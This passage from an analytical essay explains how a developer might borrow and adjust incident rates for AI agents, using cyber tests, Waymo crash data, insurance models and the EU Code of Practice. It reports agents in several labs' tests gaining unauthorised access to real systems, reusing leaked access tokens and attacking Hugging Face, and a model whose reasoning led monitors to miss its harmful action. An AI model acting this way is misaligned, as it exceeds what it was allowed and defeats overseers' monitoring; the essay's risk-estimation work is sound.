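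The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from the choice of denominator. Dividing by the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, instead of all 481 million, raises Anthropic's rate 52-fold. Dividing by the 141,006 runs in the first search raises it another 56-fold. The rate rises because the smaller totals leave out more transcripts in which an incident was unlikely, not because the models behaved worse.

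The remaining factor of about 4,900 between Anthropic's first search and AISI's Mythos 5 runs has several causes. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas in Anthropic's 141,006 runs Claude could have obtained it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. And AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI reported that the most serious attempts had failed and it had found no resulting harm, so AISI's count might be close to zero by Anthropic's definition. Zero in 122 runs would give an upper bound of 2.4%.

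The runs weren't independent either. AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions but stressed that they were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some agents left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) explained that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. So the single event in Sol's 35 runs might not have happened if AISI had tested Sol alone.

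A shared cause makes the developers' records less independent than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed them to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, although Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. For estimating how often a testing company leaves an internet connection open by mistake, the four records together provide little more than one observation, though they provide more evidence about what models do once it is open.

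OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents without the exposure data needed to calculate rates. OpenAI's account of the Irregular and AISI tests doesn't give the total number of runs, and its wider review reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used publicly exposed credentials. Engadget's report on Google describes three break-ins but doesn't give the number of runs. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* also gives no run count for Google or for Meta, which disclosed its own incident in August.

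Anthropic's seven runs, Google's three and at least one each from OpenAI and Meta make at least 12. If Irregular included all of them in its figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000, it must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations. This is a rough minimum for the total, and it can't be divided among the four developers.

OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The rate is 1 in tens of thousands if the attack counts as one incident, but between 0.7% and 7% if each participating agent is counted separately.

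None of these rates suits the invented developer, whose agent does ordinary work for customers with its safeguards on and no instructions to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The filters that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three, but a result from only three trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 14%. The developer's own clean record rules out AISI's rates for its kind of work. At those rates, it would have seen hundreds or thousands of incidents. The record is compatible with all of Anthropic's rates, so the developer can't use it to choose among them.

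### The reference class problem

The cyber tests are an example of the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class one uses. The invented developer's next run can be classed as a run by an AI agent, by a coding agent, by a coding agent with permission to delete data, or by a particular model at a particular customer. Each class has its own incident rate, and the run itself doesn't determine which rate is the right one.

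Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice, but a narrower class has fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. Two classes may also each be narrower in a different respect. For example, one record may come from an agent with the same permissions but a different model, and another from an agent with a model from the same family but fewer permissions.

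Suppose a competitor with a similar coding agent has published 8 incidents in 400,000 customer runs. That is a rate of 0.2 per 10,000 runs, with a 95% upper bound of 0.36. The competitor's agent had permission to change or delete data in 100,000 of those runs, and 6 of the 8 incidents happened there. For those runs, the rate is 0.6 per 10,000, with an upper bound of 1.18. If the developer's own agent always has this permission, these runs are the better match, but using them triples the estimate and puts the upper bound above the developer's limit of 1 per 10,000.

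Forecasters still rely on reference classes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that an "outside view", based on how similar cases turned out, is usually more realistic than reasoning from the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. Freitas-Groff cites both to support applying reference classes to an unprecedented event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans.

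Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were used and how they were combined. The weighted average for the arrival of a much more capable species was 6.69%, because many large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats. The average for known extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, was 0.005%. The result for a single class also depended on the type of average. For the species class, the geometric mean, which gives less influence to very high values, was 0.52%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary average.

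Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side responds with a class that suits its case. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the objection but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a good reason for a developer to publish the rates it rejected along with the one it chose, so that a reviewer can see whether the decision depends on a single debatable class.

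The hypothetical developer's problem is easier than estimating extinction risk in one respect. Nobody can check which reference class was best for extinction, because it has never happened. But agents delete files often enough for better counts to accumulate, so the developer can replace a poor reference class as soon as a competitor publishes a better record.

### Grading the evidence

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to decide whether a source is good enough to use. The analyst begins with a question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? For the cyber tests, the analyst could ask how many test runs with a working internet connection gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in 2026. This wording excludes most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts and any AISI runs in which the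 agent attempted something but gained no access.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately and places each in one of four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources and proxies, for instance a census with a survey of how many people have encountered a certain scam.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
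- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases in which the range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts can't agree.

An incident rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, the incident count and the exposure. For most public counts of AI incidents, and for Google's three break-ins, the exposure is a guess, so the resulting rate is also a guess even if the count is exact.

The method also has a way to put numbers on the uncertainty. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. If the errors in harm and exposure are independent and follow the bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the rate is

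ln u(rate) = √[(ln u(harm))² + (ln u(exposure))²]

If the developer knows a competitor's incidents to within a factor of 3 and its exposure to within a factor of 10, the rate is uncertain by a factor of about 13 in either direction. A borrowed rate of 1 in 50,000 could be anything from 1 in 640,000 to 1 in 3,900, a range that extends well above the developer's limit. A better exposure figure would help more than a better incident count. Halving the uncertainty factor for exposure to 5 would reduce the factor for the rate to 7, whereas a perfect incident count would only reduce it to 10.

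Mengesha and colleagues designed the method to detect trends, which are easier to estimate than the rate itself. If a database records 5% of incidents every year, it will show the growth correctly even though each year's total is one-twentieth of the true number. A developer that borrows a rate needs the level to be right, so it doesn't have this protection. It can still use the tiers, and especially the rule about abstaining. The rates from the cyber tests span seven orders of magnitude, so anyone asked how often AI agents attack real systems, with no conditions specified, should decline to answer.

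### What insurers borrow

Insurers have to price AI agents without a history of claims. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that don't mention AI, and is "largely unpriced". The company sells AI insurance, and some in the industry consider its warnings overblown. But if the finding is even roughly right, a developer can't work out an incident rate from the premiums it pays for ordinary business insurance.

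Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a pricing method that borrows outside data for the size of losses but not for their frequency. In their formula, the expected claim for one run is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the most the insurer will pay, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose every loss is $250,000, the deductible is $50,000, the cap is $1 million, the customer bears 10%, and the agent is clearly responsible. The insurer would pay $180,000 per incident. The expected claim is $9 a run at 1 incident in 20,000 runs, and $90 a run at 1 in 2,000.

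Xu and colleagues estimated the size of losses from 31 public cases. They also went through 10,037 security incidents in the public VERIS Community Database to check that their categories covered the ways organisations lose money. Their frequency estimates came from agent runs rather than from those incidents. They scored each run by what the agent did, giving most weight to actions that can't be undone, and converted the score into a probability with a formula that an insurer can recalibrate for each field of work.

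A developer can reasonably estimate the severity of an incident from other industries' records, while taking the frequency from systems much closer to its own. Rebuilding a deleted database costs about the same whether a person or an AI agent deleted it. But how often an agent deletes one depends on its permissions, its tasks and the customer's set-up, so a model that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous at a bank.

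The method is still a research proposal. Its main results come from simulated customers, and the real runs were mostly coding tasks. The risk score ranked runs only modestly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Borrowed loss sizes are also biased, because expensive failures are more likely to become public. Xu and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare policies and caution against treating them as final insurance rates.

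### Choosing before seeing the result

A developer with several defensible sources can easily choose the most convenient one, even unintentionally. Suppose each of five sources typically errs by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the five incident rates will typically be about 3.6 times too low. A reviewer could approve each source individually, because the bias comes entirely from choosing among them.

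To keep the counts from influencing the choice of source, the developer can write down the event definition, the unit of exposure, the candidate sources and the reasons for preferring one of them before anyone extracts the counts. It helps if a different person then extracts them. This won't work fully for well-known figures such as Anthropic's 3 in 141,006, which anyone qualified to choose has probably already seen. In that case, the developer can calculate its result with every candidate that passes the other tests and report whether any of them would change the decision.

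The hypothetical developer decides in advance to use customer runs of a comparable coding agent with permission to change or delete data. It rejects the cyber tests because those agents were told to attack, and the public databases because they have no exposure figures. The competitor's narrower class meets the developer's criteria and has 6 incidents in 100,000 runs, or about 1 in 16,700. At that rate, the developer would expect 1.2 incidents in its own 20,000 runs and have a 30% chance of seeing none, so having seen none doesn't contradict the borrowed rate. But the competitor's monitors may have missed some incidents, and its customers and safeguards differ from the developer's.

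## Adjusting the borrowed rate to the developer's own case

The competitor's 6 incidents in 100,000 runs reflect its own agent, customers and record-keeping. To predict its own incidents from that rate, the hypothetical developer has to correct for five differences: what each company counts as an incident, how many incidents went unrecorded, what customers use the agent for, how the underlying model behaves, and how well the safeguards work. The arithmetic is simple, but each correction rests on an assumption that is harder to get right, and the developer should write that assumption down beside the number.

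### Event definition

The developer first recounts the competitor's incidents under its own definition:

λ₁ = (K − x + y) / (c × N)

K is the number of incidents the competitor published and N is its exposure. The developer subtracts x events that it wouldn't count as incidents and adds y events that it would count but the competitor left out. If the two companies measure exposure differently, c converts one unit into the other. Suppose the competitor's descriptions show that in one of the six cases the customer cancelled the deletion before it took effect. The developer defines that as a near miss, so the rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 per 10,000 runs.

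The developer can re-sort a competitor's events under its own definition only if the published descriptions are detailed enough. Companies describe the events they counted and rarely the ones they left out, so it is usually easier to find events to remove from the count than events to add. Recounting therefore tends to lower a borrowed rate, and the developer should ask the competitor what it excluded.

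The correction can be large. Makers of self-driving cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 977 of these incidents for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. About a quarter were not crashes on a public road with the automation engaged. Some, for example, involved a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 159 to the police. The raw count was therefore about six times the number that could be compared with police records of human crashes.

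The unit of counting matters too. Waymo points out that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the company look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

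### Missed reports

If each incident had a probability r of entering the competitor's count, the developer divides by it:

λ₂ = λ₁ / r

If r, the share of incidents that are recorded, is 50%, the true rate is twice the recorded rate. Dividing the recorded rate by r assumes that r is known and is the same for every kind of incident. If severe incidents are more likely to be recorded than minor ones, a single r will overcorrect the rate of severe incidents and undercorrect the rate of minor ones.

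A company can estimate r for its own monitors using staged incidents, as described earlier, or real cases it already knows about. AISI used known cases when it measured how often models cheat in its evaluations, but it still presented its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. The hypothetical developer can't run either test on a competitor's past records.

It may be able to use capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about half the population. For incidents, the two catches are two separate ways of finding them. If one source finds n₁ incidents, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

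n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the competitor's monitor found four of its five incidents, customers reported three, and two appear on both lists. The estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so one incident probably went unnoticed and r is 5/6, or 83%. The developer's borrowed rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per 10,000. With counts this small, a standard bias correction gives 5.7 instead of 6, and one more or one fewer match would change the estimate considerably.

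Capture-recapture assumes that the two sources are independent and that every incident has the same chance of appearing in each. Real sources often violate both assumptions. If the monitor's alert prompts the customer to complain, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to spot, such as the deletion of a file that nobody opens for a year. A developer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

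When nobody knows r, the developer can still set bounds on the competitor's true rate. It can't be lower than the recorded rate of 0.5 per 10,000, because missed incidents can only add to that. If the competitor's monitoring catches at least half of all incidents, the true rate is at most 1 per 10,000. Equivalently, before any other adjustment, the true rate would exceed 1 per 10,000 only if the competitor had failed to record more than half of its incidents. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to give an exact figure for r.

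Teoh and colleagues' data show how wide such bounds can be. The researchers put robotaxi crashes that a person might or might not have reported in a "maybe" category, and counted them all as reportable. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If none of the "maybe" cases counted, there would be 25 crashes and the rate would be 88% below the human one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also gives a range, applying stricter and looser tests of reportability to both the automated and the human crashes. It compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often.

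### Mix of uses

The competitor's customers may use their agent for safer or riskier work than the developer's will. To correct for this, the developer calculates a separate rate for each type of use and weights it by that type's share of its own future runs:

λ₃ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

Here the subscripts stand for types of use, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose 80,000 of the competitor's runs were changes to software code, with two incidents, and 20,000 were work on databases, with three. The rates are 0.25 and 1.5 per 10,000. The developer expects 60% of its runs to be code changes and 40% to be database work, so the reweighted rate is

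0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.75 per 10,000

That is 1.5 times the competitor's overall rate of 0.5. With the correction for missed reports, it becomes 0.9.

Statisticians use the term transportability for the general problem of when a result from one population can be applied to another. Reweighting requires that the incident rate for each type of use is the same at both companies, and that the competitor's record covers every type the developer expects. If 10% of the developer's runs will manage cloud servers and the competitor's agent never did that, reweighting can't supply a rate for those runs. The developer has to estimate that rate separately or keep the agent away from servers until the developer has evidence.

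The categories must also capture what makes a run risky. Splitting runs by the customer's country would be easy but probably wouldn't help. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars. Dividing crashes by miles removes one problem with raw counts, but comparing the resulting rates is still unreliable if the roads, places and driving conditions differ.

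As with narrower reference classes, finer categories leave fewer incidents in each. Even with two categories, most of the developer's estimate depends on three of the five database incidents, and reweighting reduces the effective sample size from five to about 4.3. With ten categories, most would contain no incidents, and the reweighted rate would depend on which categories the five incidents happened to fall into.

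### Model capability and propensity

A more capable model can take on longer tasks and find more ways round an obstacle. Its propensity, meaning how readily it does something harmful when it has the chance, may be higher or lower. The most direct correction is to run both models through the same staged tasks and use the ratio of their failure rates:

λ₄ = λ₃ × (q_own / q_source)

Suppose the competitor sells access to its model, and the developer tests both models on 500 tasks without either company's product safeguards. The developer's model takes a destructive action in 25 tasks and the competitor's in 30. Multiplying the borrowed rate by the ratio of these counts, 0.83, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75. The difference between the models could easily be chance, since a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.4. The ratio of 0.83 still belongs in the best estimate, with the interval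 reported next to it.

Using a borrowed rate without adjusting it is risky because models can behave very differently in the same situation. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer that borrowed the newer models' rate for Mythos 5 would underestimate Mythos 5's rate by a factor of about 2.7. These percentages come from a simulation and are not incident rates, but they suggest that even a rate borrowed from the same company's models needs adjusting.

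The ratio method assumes that the gap between two models is the same in tests as in real use. Anthropic doubted this in its own recreation because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how they would behave if the same situation were real. Its pre-release tests had also failed to reveal the problem, because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

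### Safeguards

The last correction compares how many dangerous actions get past each company's safeguards. If the safeguards stop a share e of them, the rate changes to

λ₅ = λ₄ × (1 − e_own) / (1 − e_source)

Suppose the developer stages 100 dangerous actions in each product. Its own approval step and filters stop 80, and the competitor's stop 70. Then 20% get through instead of 30%, so the developer lowers the borrowed rate from 0.75 to 0.5 per 10,000. Small differences matter a lot when safeguards are very effective, because stopping 90% of actions instead of 95% doubles the number that get through.

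The formula assumes that the safeguards work as well on real failures as on staged ones, which is doubtful if the model's mistake also weakens the safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught two of Anthropic's three main incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which most needed a safeguard, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

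Some protection may also come from people outside the company's control. In AISI's tests, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project spotted and rejected the agent's malicious code. AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A developer that borrows AISI's finding of no resulting harm also assumes that people will be as alert in its own case, but its customers may be less careful.

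### The adjusted rate

The uncertainty factors in this table describe 95% ranges, as in the previous section. The factor for missed reports is a judgement, while the others come from the sample sizes.

| Step | Correction | Rate per 10,000 runs | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's published record | none | 0.60 | |
| Event definition | 5 of 6 events count | 0.50 | |
| Missed reports | divide by 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
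| Mix of uses | multiply by 1.5 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Model | multiply by 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Safeguards | multiply by 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The final rate of 1 in 20,000 is close to the developer's starting rate of 1 in 16,700 because the adjustments happened to offset each other. A reviewer who saw only those two figures wouldn't know that the estimate depends on two favourable results from the developer's own tests. Without those results, the rate would be 0.9, just under the limit.

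Combining the four factors with the formula from the previous section gives an overall factor of about 3.5. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 5,700, and the upper end is above the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000. Chance variation in the competitor's six incidents alone would have given a factor of 2.2. The adjustments make the rate more relevant but less precise, and even the wider range doesn't account for the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong.

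### How Waymo adjusts the human crash rate

Robotaxi companies have tested these methods more thoroughly than anyone in AI. Waymo uses the crash record of human drivers to judge whether its cars are safer. Its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo makes four main adjustments before comparing the two records.

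Waymo first matches its crash count to the definitions in the human data. Police records don't count vehicles that were untouched or legally parked, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car was untouched or legally parked. It then corrects the human rate of injury crashes for under-reporting, using a national estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%.

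Next, Waymo removes freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human record, because its comparison covers only ordinary streets. Finally, because human drivers crash more often in dense parts of a city, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. This is the same calculation as the developer's reweighting by type of use.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Corrected for under-reporting? |
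|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | no |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | no |

Without the under-reporting correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it, compared with 82% with the correction.

Location has a stronger influence. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who averaged over the whole urban area and did not correct for under-reporting, put the human rate at 1.27. The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference, which leaves a factor of about 3.6. Much of this probably comes from Waymo's focus on the places where its cars drive, although the years and data sources also differ. Against the lower figure, Waymo's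 rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the human one instead of 90%. Waymo is surely right that downtown San Francisco is a harder place to drive than its suburbs, but an adjustment with this much influence needs independent checking. Waymo publishes the area-by-area data needed to do this.

Waymo corrects for under-reporting by raising the human crash count to include crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS instead limited the robotaxi count to crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. Waymo's method assumes that a national estimate of under-reporting holds in its cities, while the IIHS method assumes that researchers can tell from a short and often redacted description what a reasonable person would have done. Some evidence supports the IIHS assumption, since the police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases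 and 16% of the rest.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 81% below that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own estimate of 82%. For all reportable crashes, the 68% average reduction included reductions of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

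### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) collects objections from several independent researchers. Most of the objections concern differences that Waymo's adjustments don't cover.

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Excluding freeways removes part of this difference, but people also drive on other fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or lower, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for the difference. They can't correct for time of day either, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

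Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, so fewer people could be hurt. The IIHS data support this. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 45% of those with people in the car caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 19% of those with an empty car. If the rate for empty cars had also been 45%, the number of crashes with an injury or unknown outcome would have been about 40% higher, and the 81% reduction would have been roughly 74%. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

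Koopman and Liu also questioned whether miles driven with old software should count towards the current version. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools data from its software versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes to analyse.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo's involvement in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles with American drivers' average of one death per 80 million miles. Waymo's rate looks higher, but at the human rate there would still be a 47% chance of two or more fatal crashes in that distance. Raifman and Koopman both accept that the record is too short to settle whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than human drivers'.

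Missy Cummings of George Mason University pointed to the remote staff who help Waymo's cars out of difficult situations. If the ratio of staff to cars falls as the fleet grows, the past crash rate may not hold. A company that borrowed Waymo's rate for its own robotaxis would also have to match this remote support, which the rate doesn't show.

Others dispute which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. City Journal compared it with professional drivers in New York, where Uber and Lyft drivers have slightly higher crash rates than other motorists and yellow cab drivers have higher rates still. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that compared Waymo with drivers in general and with a stricter benchmark, people driving the newest cars. The reduction in injury claims was 92% against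 drivers in general and 90% against drivers of the newest cars, so the stricter benchmark made little difference.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's record but concedes that too much of the analysis has come from Waymo's own researchers. The IIHS study has since partly addressed that problem. On the present evidence, Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The exact percentage reduction is less certain, and it would be a mistake to apply it to another company, freeways or snow.

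### When a higher rate is the cautious choice

The hypothetical developer divides the competitor's rate by the reporting probability, which is cautious because it raises the number of incidents the developer expects from its own agent. When Waymo makes the same correction to the human rate, its cars look better because they are compared with a higher rate.

In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury because its cars crash less often than human drivers. The figure is the difference between the roughly 1,020 injury crashes expected at the adjusted human rate and the roughly 180 that happened. About 330 of the 841 come from the correction for under-reporting. The correction is reasonable, and omitting it would be unfair to Waymo, but any error in it directly affects the announced figure. Waymo made no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries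 because it had no good estimate of how many go unreported. It thinks people probably under-report these too, so those two comparisons likely understate the difference between its cars and human drivers.

The same reversal can happen to an AI developer. Suppose the invented developer had defined its acceptable limit as the competitor's incident rate. Raising that rate from 0.5 to 0.9 per 10,000 would then have loosened the limit by 80%. If the developer had also used 0.9 to predict its own incidents, the prediction and the limit would have risen together, and the correction would have added no caution.

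A developer should note beside each borrowed rate whether it is using the rate as a prediction or as a standard to beat. It should then check whether its decision still holds at the highest plausible value for a prediction, or the lowest for a standard. A reviewer should be suspicious if the same file contains a generous correction to a rival's rate and none to the developer's own.

### Building a rate from factors

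Sometimes no record comes close enough to adjust. Suppose the developer also wants to use its agent for security tests inside sealed environments, and worries that one might accidentally be connected to the internet. It has no data on such accidents, but it can split the rate into parts and estimate each from a different source:

incident rate = P(unintended access) × P(harmful action, given access)

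For the first factor, suppose the developer's engineers think that 1 test in 1,000 will have an open connection. For the second, the developer borrows the rate from AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs. The product is 0.001 × 0.21, or about 2.1 in 10,000, which is roughly twice its limit.

Better network checks that reduced accidental connections to 1 in 10,000 would lower the rate to 0.21 in 10,000, even if the model's behavior stayed the same. The rate of accidental connections is also the less certain of the two factors, because it is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Sampling error alone puts the second factor between about 10% and 36%. Auditing a few thousand past test environments for open connections would therefore improve the estimate more than another 43 runs of the model.

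Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a general version of this method. They write the expected loss from a decision as

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm. If every failed output that is carried out causes harm, this chance equals the probability that a failed output is carried out. The developer can measure this probability by staging failures and counting how many its approval steps and shut-off controls stop.

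The formula holds only if automation doesn't change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah mention two ways it might. Companies may test their most automated systems more thoroughly, and those systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. A developer that applies a closely supervised system's failure rate to a highly automated one should check for both.

Srivastava and Sah's own example shows how easily their method can mislead. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They set this loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and concluded that the chance of failure was about 98%. But $440 million is what the firm lost when the failure happened, whereas the formula gives the average loss across cases with and without a failure. Each factor in the formula needs its own evidence, which working backwards from one event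 doesn't provide.

The developer's figure of 2.1 in 10,000 is right only if the second factor, which comes from AISI's runs, also holds for tests in which an accidental connection would occur. The disabled filters and AISI's broad definition of unsanctioned action, both described earlier, are reasons to doubt that it does. The developer's agent also isn't Mythos 5. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, whereas an agent in a sealed test would have been told it had no connection.

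The two factors may also share a cause. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50% of impossible tasks and 5% of possible ones, and a third of all tasks are impossible. The average is 20%. If the set-up error that opens the internet also tends to make the task impossible, the misbehavior rate to use is closer to 50%, which makes the incident rate closer to 5 in 10,000 than 2. This is realistic, since the faulty prompts in some of AISI's runs made the task look impossible. However, AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

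The developer can check this product against Anthropic's first search, which found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 0.43 in 10,000. The developer's figure is about five times that rate. If the 21% were right for Anthropic's tests, only about 29 of the runs, or 1 in 4,900, would have had a usable connection. The chance of harmful action could also have been lower than 21%, and the developer can't tell from these data which explanation is right. The developer could reasonably keep 2.1 in 10,000 as a rough estimate and add that the one independent comparison suggests it is too high.

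### The EU code's rule for similar models

The EU's Code of Practice has its own test for applying evidence from one model to another. Under Appendix 2 of the safety chapter drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a developer may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model for a particular systemic risk. One benefit is that the developer no longer has to use independent outside evaluators for that risk.

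The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have passed a full risk assessment, and in the second case the AI Office must have its report. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The code presumes that developers know enough about their own models. For someone else's model, it presumes this only if the developer has all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Few companies would give a competitor that information, so the rule is useful mainly for borrowing from one's own earlier models.

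The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

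These conditions correspond to some of the adjustments above. A developer that meets them in effect claims that the correction factors for model and safeguards are no greater than 1. The rule doesn't produce an incident rate. It resembles the "no worse than before" arguments discussed later.

The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for the benchmark scores, the known differences and the developer's knowledge of the reference model, to cover uncertainty such as measurement error and missing information. As with Measure 4.1, it gives no number, but the developer can calculate one for benchmark scores. Suppose the reference model answers 62% of 500 questions correctly and the new model answers 61%. If the two results are independent, the new model could still be up to four percentage points better at 95% confidence. The developer could rule out any improvement at that level only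 if the new model scored about 57% or less. Using more questions or comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin.

No such calculation is available for unknown differences in behaviour, which may matter more. A lower benchmark score suggests that a model can do less, but doesn't show how often it will misuse the abilities it has. Anthropic found the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 by recreating an incident, which a capability benchmark doesn't do. The third condition covers tendencies only through known differences and reasonable grounds for concern, so a developer that has never compared how two models behave could meet it just because it doesn't know of any differences. The margin for missing information ought to be widest in that case. Testing both models directly on the same staged tasks is the best way to justify a narrower one.

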